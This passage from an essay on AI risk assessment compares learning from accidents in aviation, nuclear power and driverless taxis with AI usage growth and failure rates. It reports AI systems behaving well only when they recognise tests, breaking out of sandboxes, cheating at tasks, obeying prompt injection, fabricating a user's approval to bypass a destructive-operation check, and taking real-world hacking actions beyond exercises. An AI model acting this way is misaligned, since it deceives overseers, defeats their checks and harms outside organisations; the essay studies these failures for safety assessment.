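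Suppose the car has driven the 69 million miles and its makers then update the software. If assessors were certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it would need no further testing. If they are 99 percent confident, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80 percent confident, it needs 170 million. The 170 million miles are more than the old version needed, because assessors had direct grounds for confidence in the old version but know the new one only through the comparison.

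An extremely good record can even make the comparison less useful. The longer the old version goes without a death, the more likely it is to have been exceptionally safe, and the harder it is for a new version to be at least as safe. Beyond some point, each extra mile the old version drives without a death increases the testing that the new one needs.

A record is also worth less when the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and must now drive through spring and summer. Difficult conditions make up 14 percent of the winter situations and 9 percent of the summer ones, so they assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 safe winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter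 driving adds less and less. They leave software updates for future work.

*CUBICS* (2026) describes a method that estimates failure probabilities separately for each kind of situation. The method would suit AI models too, since their uses vary widely.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that developers of driverless cars can't avoid the problem by pointing to steady improvement from version to version. The rate at which human drivers had to take over fell over the years, but that doesn't show that every update was an improvement. If the latest update made the car far more dangerous, the trend would look just as good until the next failure, which would be too late for a hazard whose first failure is a catastrophe.

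### Tests that are not independent

A thousand tests under the same favourable conditions may provide little more evidence than one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes software whose failures cluster, for example because dangerous inputs tend to follow one another. In the extreme case, a system that passes its first test passes all the later ones. A million successes are then exactly as likely as one, so the last 999,999 tests add no evidence. Salako and Zhao found that assuming that tests are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

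Assessors can include doubt about independence in the calculation by stating how confident they are that the tests are independent. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the worst case consistent with that confidence. If they are very confident in both independence and the system, the result stays close for a long time to the one that assumes independence.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that if assessors start without enough confidence in a system, further successes eventually lower their confidence. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, confidence at first rises with the number of safe decisions, but then falls towards zero if there is any doubt that the decisions are independent. A very long run of successes begins to look like one stretch of easy conditions. In some cases, assessors would be more confident after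 a few failures than after none, because the failures would show that the tests had reached difficult conditions.

A billion AI tasks performed in one calm year may be weak evidence about the risk during a war or a financial crisis, when people might use the same models very differently.

### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system that can tell it is being tested could behave well for that reason alone, as Yudkowsky fears, which would make the tests unrepresentative of how it behaves in deployment. Current models often suspect that they are being tested.

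Suppose a system has, before testing, a 50 percent chance of being safe, a 49 percent chance of being openly dangerous, and a 1 percent chance of being dangerous but behaving well in tests. If it passes enough tests, people can rule out the open danger. Safety is still 50 times as likely as hidden danger, so the chance of hidden danger has risen to about 2 percent. More tests of the same kind cannot lower it.

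Developers can respond by making tests harder to recognise. If a system recognises nine tests out of ten, a million tests still provide 100,000 useful ones. Developers can also count ordinary use, in which the system has no reason to expect a test. But a system waiting for a good opportunity to do harm could recognise that everyday tasks don't offer one, so even a long record of ordinary use would not prove the system safe. That would take other evidence, such as an examination of the system's internal workings or proof that it lacks the means to do serious harm.

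### Records that only survivors can see

A fishing net with wide holes never catches small fish, so its catch is weak evidence of how many small fish there are. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) uses this example to explain *observation selection effects*, which arise when the way people gather evidence limits what they can find. Extinction limits the evidence in a similar way, because nobody is left to record it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that people therefore tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that a record without extinction is no evidence about the risk of extinction, since anyone able to look at the record would find none, however high the risk was.

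Whether survival is evidence of safety depends on how one thinks of the observer. If 100 civilisations face no hazard and another 100 face a hazard so high that only one of them survives, then 100 of the 101 survivors are in the safe group. A civilisation that regards itself as a random survivor should therefore be 99 percent confident that it is safe. But if someone chooses one of the two groups by tossing a coin and then picks a survivor from it, that survivor has only a 50 percent chance of being in the safe group, and its survival gives it no evidence about which group it is in. *How to Select Observers* (2020) makes a similar distinction between selecting an observer directly and first selecting a world that contains observers. It finds that selection effects tend to arise in the second case, and recommends that anyone who invokes or dismisses them state their assumptions.

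The first way of reasoning seems to fit AI developers better, because they existed before the deployments and could have died in them. Before the first deployment, they could have predicted that a high hazard would probably kill them, so their survival is some evidence against one. They can also avoid much of the dispute by studying precursors, such as an AI system trying and failing to copy itself to another computer, because people would still be alive to observe the result whether or not a precursor occurred.

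## Did total accidents fall as flying, nuclear power and driverless taxis grew?

Airlines, nuclear plants and driverless taxis have all grown while their operators learned from accidents, and we can apply the halving test to their records. None of those accidents was a catastrophe in the strict sense.

### The Gore commission's worry

The airline accident rate dropped sharply between 1950 and 1970, then stayed low but stopped improving for two decades. American airlines had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) warned that if the rate stayed constant, the number of accidents would grow with traffic. It cited a Boeing projection that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week. The commission, led by Vice President Al Gore, proposed a national goal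 of cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years.

Many people scoffed at the goal of cutting fatal U.S. air crashes by 80 percent in a decade, according to AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (2006), but nine years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said the country was on course to meet it. Arkansas Online (2007) reported that fatal crashes fell by 65 percent over the decade.

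Serious jet accidents fell as flying grew. Airlines flew 15.8 million jet flights in 1995 and 30.7 million in 2015, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), so a constant accident rate would have roughly doubled the number of crashes. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 81 jets destroyed or damaged beyond repair in accidents from 2016 to 2025, or about eight a year. The report's percentages imply about sixteen a year in the previous decade.

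### Fifty years of flying

In a 2024 paper, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measured the risk that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. This risk fell about 39-fold between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022, based on figures from the paper reported in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The table combines their risk figures with Airbus's flight numbers. The last column shows how many people would have died each year if every flight had carried 100 passengers.

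| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Flights in one year of the period | Deaths a year at 100 passengers per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 8.3 million (1975) | 2,370 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 11.2 million (1985) | 1,490 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 15.8 million (1995) | 1,220 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 23.3 million (2005) | 860 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 30.7 million (2015) | 390 |

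Total accidents fell sixfold even though the number of flights almost quadrupled. Deaths also fell, but by less, because planes have become larger and fuller since the 1970s.

Airbus's figures, with interpolation between the years it gives, add up to roughly 40 million jet flights by the start of 1973 and 890 million by the middle of 2020. That is a 22-fold increase, or 4.4 doublings. Over the same period the risk per boarding halved 5.3 times, so the learning exponent is about 1.2. Flying narrowly passes the halving test, though the estimate is rough. Including flights by earlier propeller airliners would raise the exponent, and counting passengers instead of flights would probably lower it.

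Taken alone, the early years fail the halving test. Between 1973 and 1983, cumulative jet flights more than tripled, while the risk only slightly more than halved. Cumulative flights rose quickly because they started from a small base. The number of flights per year grew by only about a third, so total deaths still fell. A technology can therefore fail the test and still have fewer accidents every year if its use grows slowly enough.

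Jet aviation passes the test easily in recent decades. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate fell 60 percent between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, while departures rose 22 percent, so the number of fatal accidents halved. Jets had made 686 million departures by the end of 2014, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and 998 million by the end of 2025, according to Boeing. From the middle of the first decade to the middle of the second, cumulative departures grew from about 600 million to 855 million, or 1.43-fold. The accident rate had to fall by more than 30 percent to pass, and its 60 percent fall gives a learning exponent of about 2.5.

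That acceleration is surprising, given the reasons to expect learning to slow once the common faults are fixed. Barnett said how hard it is to keep improving at the same rate after decades of sharp gains.

The 2025 figures are less clear. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights, against an average of six a year since 2021. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, defines accidents differently and counted four, down from ten in 2024. Both organisations recorded more deaths than in the previous year, mostly because of a single crash, Air India 171. One year has too few fatal accidents to establish a trend, but IATA's five-year rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

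Slow growth in flying did much to keep total deaths down. Flights have increased by about 3 percent a year since 1975, and Barnett estimates that risk fell by about 7 percent a year. If flying had instead grown tenfold a year, as AI use does in the earlier examples, each year would have had more than nine times as many deaths as the year before, even with the same yearly fall in risk.

### Nuclear power

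The nuclear record contains far fewer accidents, and researchers disagree about which to count. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) use a list of ten accidents between 1959 and 2011 in which a reactor core at least partly melted, counting the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one. By then the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is a reactor-year), so there had been one such accident per 1,450 reactor-years.

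Engineers had expected fewer accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a narrower count of three to five core-damage accidents, but a conservative figure from the industry's own safety analyses, one per 10,000 reactor-years, would have predicted only about one.

Nine of the ten core melts happened before 1990. The number of reactors has stayed at around 430 since then, so about 9,100 of the 14,500 reactor-years came after 1990. The rate fell from one core melt per 600 reactor-years before 1990 to one per 9,100 afterwards, which looks like a decisive improvement.

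Nuclear power roughly breaks even on the halving test, where break-even means that every doubling of experience brings the same expected number of accidents. Nine accidents happened in the 12.4 doublings from the first reactor-year to 5,400, or 0.73 per doubling. One more, Fukushima, happened in the 1.4 doublings from 5,400 to 14,500, or 0.70 per doubling. The learning exponent is therefore almost exactly 1. But this result depends on Fukushima alone. Nuclear power would have passed comfortably without it, and fails if Fukushima's three reactors are counted as separate accidents.

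The published estimates are just as sensitive to Fukushima. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted a model in which the accident rate declines smoothly, and found a statistically significant fall of about 11 percent a year. That model put the risk in 2010 at about one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and including Fukushima more than tripled the estimate. They preferred another model that gives recent accidents more weight. Its estimate rose 44-fold after Fukushima, although their summary gives a factor of ten. They wrote that the accident offset decades of safety progress, at least in the estimate.

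Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, were more pessimistic. They estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found "few or no learning effects", depending on the database. They thought their results supported the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that people cannot run nuclear reactors without major accidents. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* objects to simple averages, because most core melts came early and many happened at experimental reactors. That is a good reason to think today's commercial reactors are safer than the average. But leaving out the experimental reactors also weakens the evidence for learning, because it removes some of the early accidents that made the initial rate high.

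Because there have been so few core melts, one option is to count smaller accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents with estimates of their cost. The number of accidents per reactor per year costing more than $20 million fell until about the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. They found no statistically significant fall after that. They put the current rate at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one such accident a year worldwide. The rate and the number of reactors have both been roughly flat, so the yearly total has been too.

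The cost of a typical accident fell after 1980, but the worst accidents became more expensive, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of all the damage in the database. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least that costly within 50 years. A follow-up, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015), lengthened that period to between 60 and 150 years. A drop in ordinary accidents is therefore weak evidence about the rarest and worst ones, which are the ones that matter for catastrophe.

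### Weinberg and the larger fleet

Nuclear engineers were also among the first to ask how safe a growing fleet would need to be. Countries had built or planned about 500 large reactors when Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote *The future of nuclear energy* (1981). He argued that a major commitment to nuclear power was possible only if engineers could further reduce the probability of an accident that disables a plant.

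The expected number of accidents is the risk per reactor multiplied by the number of reactors. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, point out that with 400 reactors, a risk of one in 10,000 per reactor-year means a major accident every 25 years on average. With 4,000 reactors, the same risk would mean one every two and a half years. To keep the rate at one every 25 years, each reactor would have to be ten times safer.

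In *The Second Nuclear Era* (1984), Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues estimated that changes made after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had cut the probability of a core melt in existing reactors by a factor of three to six. They concluded that even with several times as many of these improved reactors, the public would be in very little danger. This fits the arithmetic, since a sixfold cut in the risk per reactor offsets a sixfold increase in the number of reactors.

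For widespread deployment, however, Weinberg and colleagues urged governments and companies to develop new designs rather than gradually improve existing reactors. Existing reactors depended on safety equipment and operators responding correctly in an emergency, and each improvement tended to add cost and complexity. One of the new designs they favored was PIUS, a Swedish concept for which nobody had identified any sequence of events that would melt the core. In *Salvaging the Atomic Age*, Weinberg also regretted that the United States had not grouped its reactors at perhaps 25 sites, far from cities and close to people with daily experience of handling radioactivity.

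Nobody built a PIUS plant or a fleet of several thousand reactors, so it remains unknown whether gradual improvement could have kept up with a fleet that large.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the closest of these examples to AI deployment, because learned software drives its cars and they all run much the same version. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Waymo calculated that they had about 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

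Outside assessments have mostly agreed, though few are fully independent. The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles with claims against human drivers. It found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Insurance claims are a useful check because Waymo doesn't decide who files them, but Waymo staff co-wrote the study.

Waymo's driverless taxis are safer than human drivers, but they have not become much safer with use. Waymo researchers analyzed the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which ran to October 2023, and found roughly 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Mileage then grew about 18-fold in two years, and the advantage stayed about the same. The crash rate would have had to fall more than 18-fold to pass the halving test. Instead, the number of injury crashes involving Waymo cars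 has grown more or less in line with mileage. This may be partly because Waymo moved into new cities, where its cars met unfamiliar conditions.

Total road injuries can still fall, because a Waymo trip often replaces a trip with a human driver, which removes most of the risk from those miles. This is a good reason to welcome driverless taxis, but it applies to AI catastrophe only where an AI system replaces something that was likely to cause a catastrophe.

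Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. RAND's figure for showing that driverless cars are no deadlier is 275 million miles, but it applies only if nobody dies. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a Waymo car, both times after another vehicle hit it from behind. With two deaths, the same standard requires about 580 million miles. Two deaths in 127 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to more than four times it. Waymo added about 31 million miles between June and September 2025. At that pace it would reach 580 million in 2029, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. Counting only the crashes that a Waymo car caused would make its record look better, but the human rate would then need the same adjustment.

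### Why flying became safer

Barnett and Reig Torra mainly measured the decline in risk rather than explaining it, but Barnett credits extensive training, the work of regulators and accident investigators, and technology such as collision-avoidance systems.

New designs clearly mattered. Airbus sorts jets into four generations and gives the fatal accident rate of each, averaged over ten years.

| Generation | First in service | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
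|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the plane within safe limits | 0.04 |

The accidents that became rarer were ones the new technology was designed to prevent. Pilots flew working planes into the ground 87 percent less often in the third generation than in the second, and terrain warnings are meant to prevent these accidents. Loss of control in flight became 91 percent rarer in the fourth generation, whose computers guard against it. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its planes make 79 percent of fourth-generation flights. The rates also come from different decades, so part of the difference reflects better training and air traffic control.

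Airlines replace planes slowly. Thirty-seven years after fourth-generation planes entered service, they made 59 percent of flights. The older third generation made the other 41 percent but, at the rates in the table, would account for about 70 percent of expected fatal accidents. Slow replacement keeps planes with higher accident rates in the air longer, but it also gives engineers decades of experience with each design.

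An international treaty, the Chicago Convention, requires the country where an aviation accident happens to investigate it and report the causes, so what investigators learn from a crash in one country can lead to changes in planes everywhere. Manufacturers also make some changes voluntarily. The Gore commission praised Boeing for planning to modify the rudders of hundreds of 737s without waiting for a government rule.

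Even in aviation, people learn imperfectly from accidents. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 percent of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023. Completion rates ranged from 81 percent in the former Soviet states to 19 percent in Africa. Safety also varies by country. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–2022 the risk of death per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the worst group than in the best.

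Nuclear operators have also learned from particular accidents. After Three Mile Island, plants adopted new emergency procedures and acquired full-scale simulators of their own control rooms. But knowing about a danger helps only if operators and regulators act on it. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, researchers had documented waves of more than ten metres near Fukushima by the 1980s, but both the plant's operator and its regulator ignored this evidence.

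### What AI has of this

AI has only some of these advantages. California and the European Union require the largest developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. But AI has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently and publishes its findings. Developers mostly decide which failures to describe in public.

Regulators also have less control over AI models than over planes. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of plane until a regulator has certified it. Regulators can also ground a type already in service, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashed, in 2018 and 2019. In the United States, no agency has to approve an AI model before its release, and once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it from use.

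AI developers can repair every copy on their servers overnight, which is a large advantage over airlines, which have to modify their planes one by one. The first repair may not be enough, though. When Waymo cars in Austin drove past stopped school buses in 2025, the company could send a correction to the whole fleet, but the local school district reported further violations after the first update.

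The biggest difference between aviation and AI is that aviation could learn from fatal accidents. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents with commercial jets since 1959, and aviation became safe by studying those accidents and thousands of lesser ones. Most of those lessons would not have been available if the industry had needed to avoid the first fatal crash. An AI developer who wants to avoid the first catastrophe has to learn everything from lesser failures. Aviation's exponent of 1.2 or more is therefore probably optimistic as a guide to AI catastrophe, even if AI companies copied all of aviation's institutions.

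### The technologies that are missing

People choose examples like flying because they went well. A technology that stays dangerous rarely reaches a billion uses, because governments restrict it, insurers refuse to cover it or customers stay away. Most technologies that grew very large are therefore ones that became safe, and judging from them makes learning look more reliable than it is.

Total nuclear accidents stayed level partly because the industry stopped expanding. American utilities ordered no new reactors after 1978, and between then and 1983 they cancelled 58 that they had ordered or begun to build. The accident at Three Mile Island and rising costs were among the reasons. Worldwide, the number of reactors stopped growing around 1990. The rate of costly accidents per reactor has not clearly fallen since Chernobyl, so a fleet that kept growing would probably have had more of them.

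Judging driverless taxis by Waymo alone introduces the same selection, because it leaves out Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that was Waymo's main American rival until October 2023. That month, a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in 2024.

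Even aviation's figures leave out some early failures, because Airbus's statistics begin in 1958 and Boeing's in 1959. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and authorities grounded it in 1954 after several had broken apart in the air.

Restricting a technology can also keep total risk bounded, and it worked in these cases because the accidents that prompted it were survivable. Regulators could wait for Three Mile Island or Cruise's crash before deciding that the technology was growing too fast. If a technology could cause a catastrophe, they would have to restrict it on the evidence of near misses, while its record still looked as clean as a safe technology's.

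## How fast is AI use growing, and is the measured failure rate falling faster?

Anyone can calculate an accident rate for flying because airlines report their flights and investigators count the crashes. A failure rate for AI is harder to calculate because companies seldom publish usage and failure figures for the same model over the same period.

### Users, tokens and task length

Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users by August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026), after gaining 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). This growth of about 54 percent a year can't last, because at that rate the app would have more users than there are people in about five years.

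Use per person can keep growing for longer. Other companies connect their software to Google's models through an interface called an API. Rijo reports that traffic through the API rose 40 percent in three months, to almost 32 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute. If it kept growing at that rate for a year, it would be 3.8 times as large, but one quarter is a short period to extrapolate from. The figure also leaves out the Gemini app.

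A new model can also be used very heavily soon after its release. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and by 4 December customers had put 100 trillion tokens through its API, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). If a typical task takes 10,000 tokens (an assumption, since Google gives no figure), that is ten billion tasks in 16 days. A flaw that triggers once in a billion tasks would first trigger within two days on average, leaving developers little time to learn from any milder warnings.

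The tasks that AI agents can complete are also getting longer. An agent's *time horizon*, METR's term for what Ord called its half-life, is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

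Time horizons used to grow more slowly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically (3.3-fold growth per year), 185 days in 2024 (3.9-fold) and 135 days in the first part of 2025 (6.5-fold).

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's test of Claude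 Opus 4.6 in early 2026 gave an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. She explains that the test had too few very long tasks to tell the best models apart.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally easy for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

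| Measure | Latest figure | Growth per year | Yearly fall in hazard per unit that would cancel the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the Gemini app | over 1 billion | 1.5-fold | 35% |
| Tokens through Google's API | almost 32 billion a minute | 3.8-fold, if the latest quarter is typical | 74% |
| METR's time horizon | up to 27 hours | 10-fold | 90% |

Tokens are probably the best of these measures of exposure. A person who runs ten agents at once counts as one user, but the traffic figure includes the tokens of all ten. Time horizons measure what models can do, but people may give them much shorter tasks. Longer tasks also use more tokens, so multiplying growth in tokens by growth in task length would count the same increase twice. Token counts can overstate growth in exposure, because a model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens for the same job.

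### Failure rates from one model to the next

Developers release each major model with a *system card*, a long report on the model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. Anthropic's cards are especially useful here because they often give results for several models on the same test. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations.

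The largest recent improvement is in how often Anthropic's Mythos models break out of a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often each model used passwords, keys or files from outside it. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did so in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 percent (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the decline.

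That is nearly a thirteenfold fall in five months, but most of it came early. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was already at 3.3 percent, and the difference between that and 3.1 may be chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise found that Mythos 5.1 tried to reach outside its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5, and about as often as Opus 5. If Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this, a comparison that starts with it exaggerates the long-term trend.

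Another of Anthropic's tests shows a similar drop. It measures how often models cheat at desktop computer tasks by taking shortcuts instead of doing what the task intends. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate as 3.8 percent when its instructions told it not to cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated 31.6 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 20.6 percent.

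Broader measures have moved less consistently. In Anthropic's automated audit, AI investigators put a model through many scenarios and score its behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 misbehaved about as much as Opus 4.8. It then called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, but Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most measures but remained behind the company's larger recent models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents less often than any other model in the comparison, though it resisted hidden instructions at least as well as Opus 5 on every test in the card.

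Hidden instructions of this kind are called *prompt injection*. An attacker puts them in a web page or file that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. Attackers can try as often as they like, so even a small chance of success per attempt can add up to a large risk. In Anthropic's coding tests, with its safeguards switched on, 34 percent of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 13 percent against Fable 5.1. But the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and succeeded at least once in 39 scenarios against Fable 5 and in 36 against Fable 5.1. A persistent attacker was therefore almost as likely to succeed at least once against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

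When a safeguard flags a request as too risky for Fable 5.1, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the coding test, before Anthropic added its protections against prompt injection, attacks succeeded only on requests passed to Opus 4.8. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If those requests were independent, the rule of three would put Fable 5.1's own failure rate below about 0.1 percent, but they came from only 40 scenarios, so they were not fully independent. Still, the result shows that a system's failure rate can depend more on an older fallback model than on its newest model.

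### Failures compared with growth in use

The table sets these falls against the growth in Google's API traffic, assuming that traffic grew 40 percent every three months.

| Test | Earlier rate | Later rate | Fall | Growth in traffic over the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using passwords or files from outside the sandbox | 39% (Mythos 5, June) | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2, November) | 12.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
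| Prompt injection in coding, with safeguards | 34.1% (Fable 5, June) | 12.8% (Fable 5.1, September) | 2.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Prompt injection in computer use, with safeguards | 1.9% (Fable 5, June) | 0.07% (Fable 5.1, September) | 27-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Prompt injection in web browsing, without safeguards | 6.0% (Fable 5, June) | 2.6% (Fable 5.1, September) | 2.3-fold | 1.4-fold |

Every failure rate in the table fell faster than traffic grew. If the rates and the traffic came from the same system, its total failures would have fallen, and it would have passed the halving test for these months.

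However, the failure rates are for Anthropic's models while the traffic figures are for Google's, and Anthropic's traffic may have grown much faster or slower than Google's. The tests measure how often a model fails in situations designed to make it fail, and nobody knows how often such situations come up in ordinary use. If people connected agents to sensitive systems ten times as often, the number of dangerous situations would rise tenfold even if the number of tokens stayed the same.

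Some of these percentages are based on very small counts. The 0.07 percent in computer use is two successful attacks out of 2,800, and Anthropic says the difference from Opus 5, which had five, could be noise. The results also cover only five months, which is too short to show that developers could keep up such a pace, as they would have to for total risk to stay bounded. Comparing a different pair of models could also make the trend look worse. Sonnet 5, for example, resisted prompt injection in web browsing about nine times better than Fable 5.1 when both ran without safeguards.

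So there is still no valid comparison between how fast use of a developer's models is growing and how often those models fail in that use. For that, a company would have to publish how many tasks its models perform and how many serious failures it finds among them, counted the same way for every model.

### Failures in real use

The closest figure to this comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of its models, which also covers test runs. Monitors found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single responses from the model). In one case, a check required the user's approval before a destructive operation, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic gave the same upper bound for Opus 5 and described its rate as comparable to that of Mythos 5.

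At a rate of one failure in 10,000 completions, a single user would rarely see a failure, but a billion completions would include 100,000. A rate reported only as below 0.01 percent also doesn't show whether failures are becoming rarer, because the true rate could have fallen tenfold or doubled from one model to the next and stayed under that limit. If the true rate has stayed the same, total failures have grown as fast as use.

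Rates are much higher in more demanding situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, where it had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is more than 2,000 times the upper limit on the rate for Anthropic's internal use.

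Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by one outside company. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

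Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises. It then found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of test and from training, found no others as serious. The rate is one incident per 47,000 transcripts based on the first search, or one per 120 million based on the wider one. Neither is a rate for ordinary use. Almost all of the 481 million transcripts came from situations unlike the one that caused the incidents, so adding more of them lowers the measured rate without making any model safer.

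Public databases cover more developers, but are even harder to turn into rates, partly because they don't record how many uses of AI went well. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, searches news articles automatically. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. As with Norway's railway incidents, a rising count could mean more danger or more careful reporting, and journalists may have become more interested in AI. They also tend to cover large American companies and unusual stories, and they can't report a failure that nobody outside a company knows about. Even Anthropic didn't discover the fourth unauthorised intrusion, which happened in January 2026, until August.

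In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents. It did so even though the rate of sandbox escapes in its own tests was falling, which is reasonable, since the incidents showed that those tests had been missing things.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

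Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures, because a developer might test a model on a few thousand queries before users send it billions. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well.

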